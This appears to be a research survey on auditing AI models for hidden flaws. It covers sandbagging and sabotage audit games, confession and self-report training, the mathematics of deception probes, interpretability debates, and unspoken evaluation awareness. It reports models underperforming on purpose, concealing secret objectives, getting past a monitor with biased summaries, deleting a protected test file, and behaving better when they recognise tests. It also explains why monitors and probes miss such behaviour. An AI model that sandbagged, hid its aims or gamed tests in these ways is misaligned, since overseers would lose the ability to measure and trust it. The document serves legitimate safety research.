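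Black-box methods failed mainly because the red team had trained the underperformers to copy a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked like those of a model that really was weaker. Probes correctly flagged one underperformer on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. Internals gave better evidence than questioning did, but the blue team could not act on it because they could not tell which detections were correct.

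Training did better than both. After seeing a single correct answer to a test question, every underperforming model regained its full performance. Some models that had not been holding back also improved, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been. But if an overseer has the right to train a model and mainly wants to know how capable it is, she can train it this way and measure it again without settling whether it was hiding anything.

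Overseers have less need to read a model's internals when the model makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then read the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them.

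### Training models to report on themselves

Some researchers have tried to make self-reports more honest instead of bypassing them. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each exchange, the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The exchanges contained nothing about secret objectives.

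Li and colleagues then prompted the model with a task and a second objective to keep confidential, such as booking flights only on American Airlines even when they cost far more. When asked, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, while the retrained one nearly always admitted it. The retrained model's answers scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many real cases a test catches with how many of its alarms are correct. It falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Questioning also recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

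The training worked best when the model had produced the wrong answers itself. When the researchers trained it only to admit errors they had supplied, they recovered no details of its secret objectives in later questioning. They also tried questions so hard that the model was confidently wrong. Training it to give the factually correct verdict on those answers had little effect on its honesty elsewhere, while training it to report what it seemed to believe had a large effect. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report what it believes.

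Li and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation, which is that the secret objective was in the prompt, so the model could report it by repeating an instruction it had just read. A model that acquired an objective gradually during training might pursue it without being able to describe it. The retrained model was also somewhat more likely to disobey instructions in its prompt, which may have made it more likely to break confidentiality.

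OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model answers and then writes a separate report listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it did. A second system scores this confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

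OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. In one experiment it deliberately used a weak scoring system, which the model learned to fool in its answers while its confessions became more accurate. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI estimates a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess. As worded, that is a share of all answers, so if the model had broken instructions in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI says that in most of these cases the model did not realise it had done anything wrong.

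Self-report can also involve changing a model's internals. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one model, planted a known behaviour in each, and trained a single small add-on that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new model built on the same base and ask it what is unusual about its behaviour. An AuditBench agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the best earlier tool at 53%, but the lead would shrink to about one point under the version of AuditBench that gives 58.0% for text completion.

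They also tried the add-on on a public copy of Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective model. The answers described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the add-on, but never mentioned the common cause that the human teams had found, which was that the model was trying to please reward models. For the UK institute's underperforming models, 33.0% of answers with the add-on claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers about other models, where the claim was false.

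### When to believe a confession

Many confessions are about conduct, which an overseer can check. In OpenAI's example, a model that was supposed to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words added false word counts to its text. It later admitted this, and anyone can confirm the admission by counting the words. If a model's confessions match such checks over thousands of cases, overseers can reasonably rely on them for similar conduct when nobody has time to check.

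That record provides much less evidence about confessions of aims. Logs don't record aims, so researchers can check such a confession only on models whose aims they planted. The most convincing test would train models to have an objective and conceal it, and would include normal models to count false confessions. The tests of introspection adapters come closest to this, but the adapters missed the main objective in the most relevant case. The tests of OpenAI's confessions mostly concern whether a model followed instructions, and Li and colleagues tested objectives that the model could read in its prompt.

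OpenAI doesn't lower the reward for a bad answer when the model confesses to it, but a developer who learns of a bad habit from a confession will presumably try to train it out. A language model that cared about keeping its objective, and understood how developers use confessions, would have much the same reason to keep quiet as the CEO in Adams and Ferreira's model. None of these experiments tested a language model like that.

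### What the developer supplied

Whoever ran these tests also decided what the auditors could use and held the answer key.

| Test | Who supplied the model and its flaw | Training data for the auditors | Tools | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objectives game | Anthropic | Yes, for three of four teams | Weights and activations for those three, chat for the fourth | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's investigator agent | Anthropic | Yes, searchable | Anthropic's own, including interpretability | Anthropic |
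| Sheshadri and colleagues | Meta's public weights, with flaws added by the researchers, several of them at Anthropic | No | The researchers' own, plus sparse autoencoders from the company Goodfire | The researchers, who published it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Meta's public weights, with flaws added by the red team | No | The blue team's own, with model training allowed in the second phase | The red team |
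| Treutlein and colleagues | Anthropic | No | Anthropic's automated agent and its transcripts | Anthropic |
| Li and colleagues | OpenAI's model, with objectives the researchers put in the prompt | No | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without activations | The researchers |
| OpenAI's confessions | OpenAI | OpenAI's own staff ran the tests | OpenAI's own | OpenAI |

In four of the seven audits, the developer supplied everything, so the public depends on the developer's account of how well its own auditing works. Outsiders can repeat AuditBench and the UK game because the researchers published the models. The researchers could do so only because Meta had published the underlying weights. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the weights of their leading models.

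### From planted flaws to natural ones

Anthropic has used its auditing agents on real models, and one agent found a tendency in Claude 4 that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Nobody had planted this tendency, so the agents can find behaviours that arise naturally. However, nobody knows how many others they missed, because real models, unlike those in audit games, come without a list of behaviours to check the findings against.

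Serious flaws are also likely to be rarer in real models than in games, which makes alarms harder to trust. Suppose a method catches 90% of models with a hidden objective and wrongly flags 10% of those without one. In a game where three out of five models have a hidden objective, about 93% of its alarms are correct. If only one real model in a hundred had one, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Few of these tests measured false alarms well. AuditBench has no clean models, and the UK game had three in its final round. The blue team accused all three in the first phase.

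Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations. A flaw that developed over months of ordinary training could be more spread out, and might be present in every version of the model an auditor can compare. When Shenoy and colleagues planted a behaviour before training their add-on instead of after, the share of answers that revealed it fell from 22–26% to 8–10%.

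In other ways planted flaws may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained underperformance directly into the models, as a malicious developer might. A model that decided to underperform might have to reason about when to do it, and an overseer could notice that reasoning. But such a model might adapt to the auditors, which a model with a fixed password can't do. So nobody can simply adjust the success rates up or down to estimate how real audits would go.

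Researchers have begun to study flaws that nobody planted. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available models that other people had adapted for their own purposes. They ran safety tests on each model before and after its adaptation, then trained add-ons to describe how the model had changed. The add-ons also worked to some extent on models and types of harm that were not in their training data. This setup is closer to a real audit, but the correct descriptions came from the safety tests, so the researchers could check the add-ons only on changes that those tests measure.

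Some methods, such as the one proposed in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), need examples of the unwanted behaviour before they can detect it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a broader objection in reply to *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025). He argued that great science comes from new concepts, which researchers can't score against the old ones. Researchers who choose tools by their score on 14 known behaviours will get better at finding those kinds of behaviour, but a real model's most serious flaw may be one that nobody has thought to plant.

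## Probes for deception, and how complete a reading can be

An audit of a single model takes days, so nobody can audit every conversation. A probe can run on all of them, because the model computes the activations anyway and scoring them takes very little extra arithmetic. But somebody has to decide in advance what the probe should detect. Some researchers build probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, but much of the work on dishonest models has gone into probes for deception.

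### How a linear probe works

The builder starts with two sets of texts, one honest and one deceptive. Often she gets them by telling a model to speak first as an honest person and then as a dishonest one, making statements about simple facts each time. She runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer, one of the successive stages of the computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the Meta model used in AuditBench, each layer produces 8,192 numbers for every word or piece of a word. She averages each of these numbers across the whole reply to get one list of 8,192 numbers, *a*.

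The probe itself is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in *a*, and a constant *b*:

- *score* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*
- *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*score*))

The second line turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the builder can read as an estimated probability that the text is deceptive. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²

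Here *y* is the label, 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one. The sum becomes large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of a few training texts.

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, and training had produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A reply with average activations (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so *p* would be 0.82. A reply with (0.5, 1) would score −1, and *p* would be 0.27. If the builder set the threshold at 0.5, only the first reply would raise an alarm, and at 0.9 neither would.

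To choose a threshold, the builder can run the probe over ordinary conversations and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. She is then choosing a false-alarm rate of 1%, which holds only for conversations like the ones she used. Customers who write a lot of crime fiction might set off the probe far more often.

### What deception probes have caught

The usual starting point is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using either instructed honest and dishonest statements or short role-playing scenarios, and tested them on more realistic behaviour, such as concealing insider trading from a boss and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. A randomly chosen deceptive reply scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With the threshold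 set for 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

It is encouraging that a probe trained on such simple examples worked on insider trading at all. But a person who read the transcript would also notice the lie, because both the tip and the later denial are in it. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) therefore asked how much a probe adds for a monitor that can already read the transcript. They describe the gain as weak but encouraging.

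Probes would be most valuable for lies that a reader can't spot. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, including such cases. The detection methods tested on it, which included probes, systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone couldn't show whether the model had lied. Harmless quirks can also trigger probes, as the double negatives did in the UK institute's audit game.

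Google already uses probes on conversations with its Gemini models to catch misuse by customers, not deception by the model. Kramár and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing designs worked poorly when moved from short texts to long ones. New designs and more varied training data helped. Pairing a probe, which takes little compute, with a language model that reads the conversation gave the best accuracy for the compute used. Misuse is easier to detect than deception in one important respect, because a person can usually tell from the text whether a customer is asking for help with a cyberattack.

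Probes can also lose reliability when a developer trains a model against them.

### One million transcripts

Suppose a developer runs a deception probe over one million transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe flags 95% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the rest.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

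Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. An overseer who treated every alarm as correct would falsely accuse the model 9,999 times, and one who read a few dozen and dismissed the rest would probably never see a real case.

The total number of alarms wouldn't help her either. A batch of a million conversations has only 95 true alarms, and the number of false alarms would vary by about 100 between batches by chance alone. So if a developer reports that the probe flagged about 1% of conversations, as expected, a regulator learns almost nothing about whether the model deceives anyone.

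But the alarms do narrow the overseer's search. About one in 106 flagged transcripts is deceptive, compared with one in 10,000 overall. At five minutes each, a person would need 841 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read all the flagged transcripts. The overseer could have a language model read them first. If it kept 90% of the true alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 86 real cases and 100 false ones would remain, which she could read in two days.

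That calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the probe wrongly flags conversations that are only about lying, a language model may well flag the same ones, and the second check would then clear far fewer false alarms. She can get a different kind of evidence by replaying a suspicious conversation with one fact changed.

She may not need all 95 cases, since one confirmed lie could justify a full audit of the model. A probe that misses one case in twenty is therefore quite useful for a model that deceives people regularly. It is much less reassuring for a model that might deceive its overseers only once, when it matters. An overseer can also respond to an alarm with a mild measure, such as making an agent wait for a second check before it deletes files, so that the 9,999 false alarms cause some delay but no accusations.

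### Where the labels come from

The 95% and 1% figures are accurate only if somebody knew which test transcripts were deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also worked on the probes that caught 95% to 99%.

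Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, where a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, whereas an opossum plays dead by instinct. Researchers can easily train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but such a model is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that reflexes and bluffs look alike inside a network, so a probe could detect one and miss the other.

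It can be hard to tell whether a model planned to deceive its monitor or just picked up a habit that had the same effect. One experiment trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding bias against certain nationalities and penalising any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same in either case.

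Many test sets also ask the model to play a part. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret-service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. That would count as dishonest under MASK, though Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often named AI researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The insider-trading test has a similar problem, because its prompt tells the model to play a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that does well on that test may be detecting that the model is playing a liar.

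A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it kept saying so under questioning and stopped only when given strong evidence or unusual prompts. By contrast, it almost always dropped its MASK characters as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, a researcher who labelled its answer a lie would have mislabelled an honest mistake.

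Deception probes usually depend on self-report through their training labels. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believed, and she usually finds out by asking it in another setting. Suppose a model says in a neutral conversation that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, then says in a sales role that it is safe. She labels the second answer a lie because she takes the first to be candid. If the model gave the false answer both times, she would label both answers honest, and the probe would be trained on those wrong labels.

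The other sources of labels have related problems. A researcher can label a reply as deceptive when the model's chain of thought states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models, but it would label a deceptive reply as honest whenever the chain of thought didn't state the intention, and the probe might learn only to recognise words about deceiving. Researchers can instead train a false belief into a model, but they then have to check that the model holds it, largely by the same methods they would use on any other belief. At an AI company, the developer's own staff usually decide how to label doubtful cases.

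A probe still depends less on the model's word than a report does. The model's answers affect the training examples, but scoring a new conversation doesn't require asking the model anything. Some labels don't depend on the model's word at all. If a coding agent reports that it read every file but the log shows that it opened only half of them, the report can be labeled false from the log. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be better subjects than chatbots because their actions can contradict their claims. A probe trained on such cases would have more reliable labels, but they would cover only false claims about what the agent did, so the probe might not detect false claims about its aims.

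An outsider could reduce her reliance on the developer in a similar way. She could write her own test transcripts, have the developer run the probe on them, and keep the labels to herself until she had the scores. She would still have to trust that the developer ran the same probe and model it uses for customers.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can yet test whether probes detect strategic deception, but they don't claim that probes fail to detect it. An overseer would struggle to defend stopping a release because of a probe's alarms alone.

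### The hope of reading everything

A probe detects a property that somebody has already thought of. To conclude that a model has no deceptive aims, an overseer would need something closer to a complete account of the network, so that she could rule out any mechanism that produces deception.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for trying to develop the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models. He hoped this check-up would have a high chance of revealing a tendency to lie or seek power. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a line quoted in SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026). He gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

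Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that nothing in a network is physically hidden, because researchers have all the weights and activations and can observe whatever happens inside if they know how to look. For most leading models, however, only the developer has the weights. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells interpretability tools.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on labels, took a more pessimistic view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Existing tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and researchers have no list of what the network actually contains to check their findings against. They can sometimes find the mechanism behind a deception and so show that a model is deceiving someone, but to show that it isn't, they would have to know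 that they had missed nothing. Nanda did not think black-box methods would do better. He recommended using interpretability as one layer of defence among several, which is roughly how the overseer with 10,094 alarms has to use her probe.

Other leading researchers shared his doubts that a reading could be complete. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, a founder of the field, who said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Even *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for pursuing full understanding, concedes that such understanding may be impossible.

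### Cammarata's claim that networks are already readable

Part of this pessimism came from work on neurons, the individual units that do much of a network's computation. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, a person can't read the neurons directly, which is why auditors turned to sparse autoencoders.

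On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped publish the cat-and-car example, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He wrote that the neuron detects a V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

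He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts got that way through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too, and then things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would conclude that the neuron detected unrelated things.

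In an early check of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a pole. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. He warns that these figures depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as "one thing".

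Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Even in that comparison, the tools had changed, and his idea of a single meaning may have changed too.

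If he is right, auditors could read the neurons directly, without relying on whoever trained the autoencoder. That would also change how people look for deception. In passages that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata treats deception as a useful starting concept that probably covers many smaller mechanisms. He expects it to be easier to map the whole network and then see which parts contribute to deceiving people than to search for one fuzzy concept among thousands of unknown neurons, as a deception probe does.

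### Readable parts and readable wholes

The first detailed evidence came from Goodfire itself. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight model. AI agents examined neurons and wrote a short description of what each one responds to. Using a neuron's description, a separate judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. In other tests, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

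An AI system wrote these descriptions, but nobody has to trust them, because a wrong description would predict the neuron's behaviour badly. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, though, so "place names in the western US" might pass as a description of a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, and that the descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly.

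An experiment supports the focus on strong activations. Setting the weakest 92.2% to zero made the model's errors in predicting text only 2.9% larger, so the strong activations account for most of the model's performance on ordinary text. However, an overseer may care about behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a mechanism that rare would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

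Researchers outside Goodfire could check some of this because the models are public. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a small Llama model adds the name John both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks incoherent to someone who sees only the inputs. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons tend to be related to the fact, so a person can still read them, but has to read many together.

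In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the weak-activation test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose, and was about twenty times higher in the largest Gemma than in the smallest. Explaining one step of a larger model's work therefore requires reading more neurons, even if the meaning of each one is clear.

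In his reply to Cammarata, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also said understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks.

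GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and even more groups of three. Researchers wouldn't need to check every pair, because most presumably have little to do with each other and the weights show which neurons feed into which. Cammarata also expects each neuron that researchers explain to narrow down the possible explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. This is still a hypothesis, and whether the narrowing happens fast enough has to be settled by experiment.

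Other critics doubt that researchers are close to fully understanding a model's internals. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. This may be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could understand nearly every part of a model individually without knowing what the parts do together.

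Nanda's objection holds even if Cammarata's figures are right. In a network with a million neurons, 3% unexplained would leave 30,000, and an overseer has no particular reason to think that a rare deceptive mechanism would lie outside those. But Cammarata's work could make an existing mechanism much easier to find, which Nanda never ruled out. One way to measure the improvement would be to repeat the hidden-objective game with a team that has only the weights and a set of neuron descriptions, without training data or chat. If that team found the objective, its success would clearly be due to the internals, which nobody could say of the teams that won in 2025.

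## What models recognise about being tested but do not say

Safety testers put an AI model in an invented situation, watch what it does, and infer what it would do for customers. That inference fails if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model would help with a crime in 2% of real conversations that invite it to, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers would see it help in 0.2% of their conversations, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Testers could throw out every conversation in which the model mentions being tested, but that works only if the model writes it down when it recognises a test.

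A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave as it would have anyway. An overseer therefore needs to know how often a model recognises a test without saying so, and whether that recognition changes its behaviour.

### Counting unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls awareness of being evaluated "verbalized" when the model's reasoning or reply mentions it, and "latent" when methods that read the model's internals suggest it is present. Anthropic calls latent awareness "unverbalized" when the model does not mention it.

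The researchers looked for all of these in automated audits, where an AI agent holds simulated conversations with the model. They first removed conversations whose setup mentioned evaluation or monitoring. Then they recorded the activations at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about the reply it is about to give. An activation verbalizer, a copy of the model trained to turn activations into English, described each one. A grader then checked the descriptions for signs that the model took the conversation for a test.

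Anthropic found no awareness of being tested in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% with only unspoken awareness, 0.8% with only spoken awareness, and 0.3% with both.

The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns in total, and the verbalizer detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. It probably missed the rest because it read the model's internals only at the moment before each reply, when the model had not yet started reasoning. It may have missed unspoken awareness for the same reason.

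The figure also depends heavily on whether turns or conversations are counted. About 29% of conversations showed unspoken awareness at least once. The two figures are compatible, because if each turn had an independent 6.5% chance of showing it, about 29% of five-turn conversations would show it at least once.

Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code, its coding agent. Only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed latent awareness, and the model never mentioned a test. This suggests that the verbalizer does not mention tests at random. But coding sessions are calmer than most audits, and Anthropic warns that false signs of awareness could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

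In one audit, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real. The verbalizer's description of the same conversation included the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". A tester with only the transcript would have concluded that the model took the situation seriously and refused.

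Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, using the general method described for deception. The probe was noisy, and its results agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. The researchers were more confident when both tools flagged the same transcript, but weak agreement means at least one of them is often wrong.

The tools also gave conflicting results on a training task in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading at about 10% of positions in the text, while the sparse autoencoder showed no sign that the model was thinking about a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because the mentions were so frequent, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. This may be right, but a systematic error in the verbalizer could have produced all of the mentions.

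### Training a natural language autoencoder

The verbalizer is half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. The other half, the reconstructor, tries to work out the original activation from the description alone. Each round of training has four steps:

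1. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and record an activation, *h*, at one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after that same layer, reads the description and produces an estimate, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. It also makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to close estimates.

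The error is ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. To score a finished NLA, the researchers compare its average error with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Suppose there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average every time gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor produced (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, its error would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the score would be 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

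This score does not require the description to be true or in English. A verbalizer could get a perfect score with a private code that the reconstructor had learned to read. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train both halves on passages summarised by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the passage ends. This preliminary training gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier style.

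To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. In tests on questions with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative as training went on.

### Invented details in fluent descriptions

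When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the NLA correctly indicated that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". But the same description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Another description wrongly included a particular royal chronicle among the things mentioned in a passage on Korean historical records.

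Training could allow this. Even if a Korean chronicle is invented, its name suggests Korean history, royal courts and old documents, so it may help the reconstructor recover an activation that represents those things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor can't be used to reliably identify false claims.

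They found that false claims were common but that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), however, reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's remedy is to score a description by the range of activations that would fit it, instead of by one reconstruction. In tests on three families of models, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in invented details.

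Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score itself is the problem, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. If somebody at a party points out "the Norwegian by the window", you may find the right man even though he is Danish. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system of this kind by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

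If a description of a model's internal state mentions a jacket that appears nowhere in the transcript, anyone with the transcript can catch the error. A claim that the model suspects a test is much harder to check, because the transcript may show no sign of suspicion whether or not the claim is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately instead of relying on the overall score, but this helps only when there is some way to find out whether the claim is true.

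### What the 16% measures

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. The figure comes from a single test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and does not cover Mythos Preview.

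The 16% is also a share of whole transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random positions in the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 suggested it. If each description had an independent 0.35% chance of suggesting awareness, 16% of transcripts would be counted. So comparing the 16% with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview can't show whether awareness rose or fell.

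Comparisons made with the same 50-position rule are more informative. The rule flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, but under 1% of the ordinary conversations in Anthropic's sample. It also flagged two of 50 Claude Code sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

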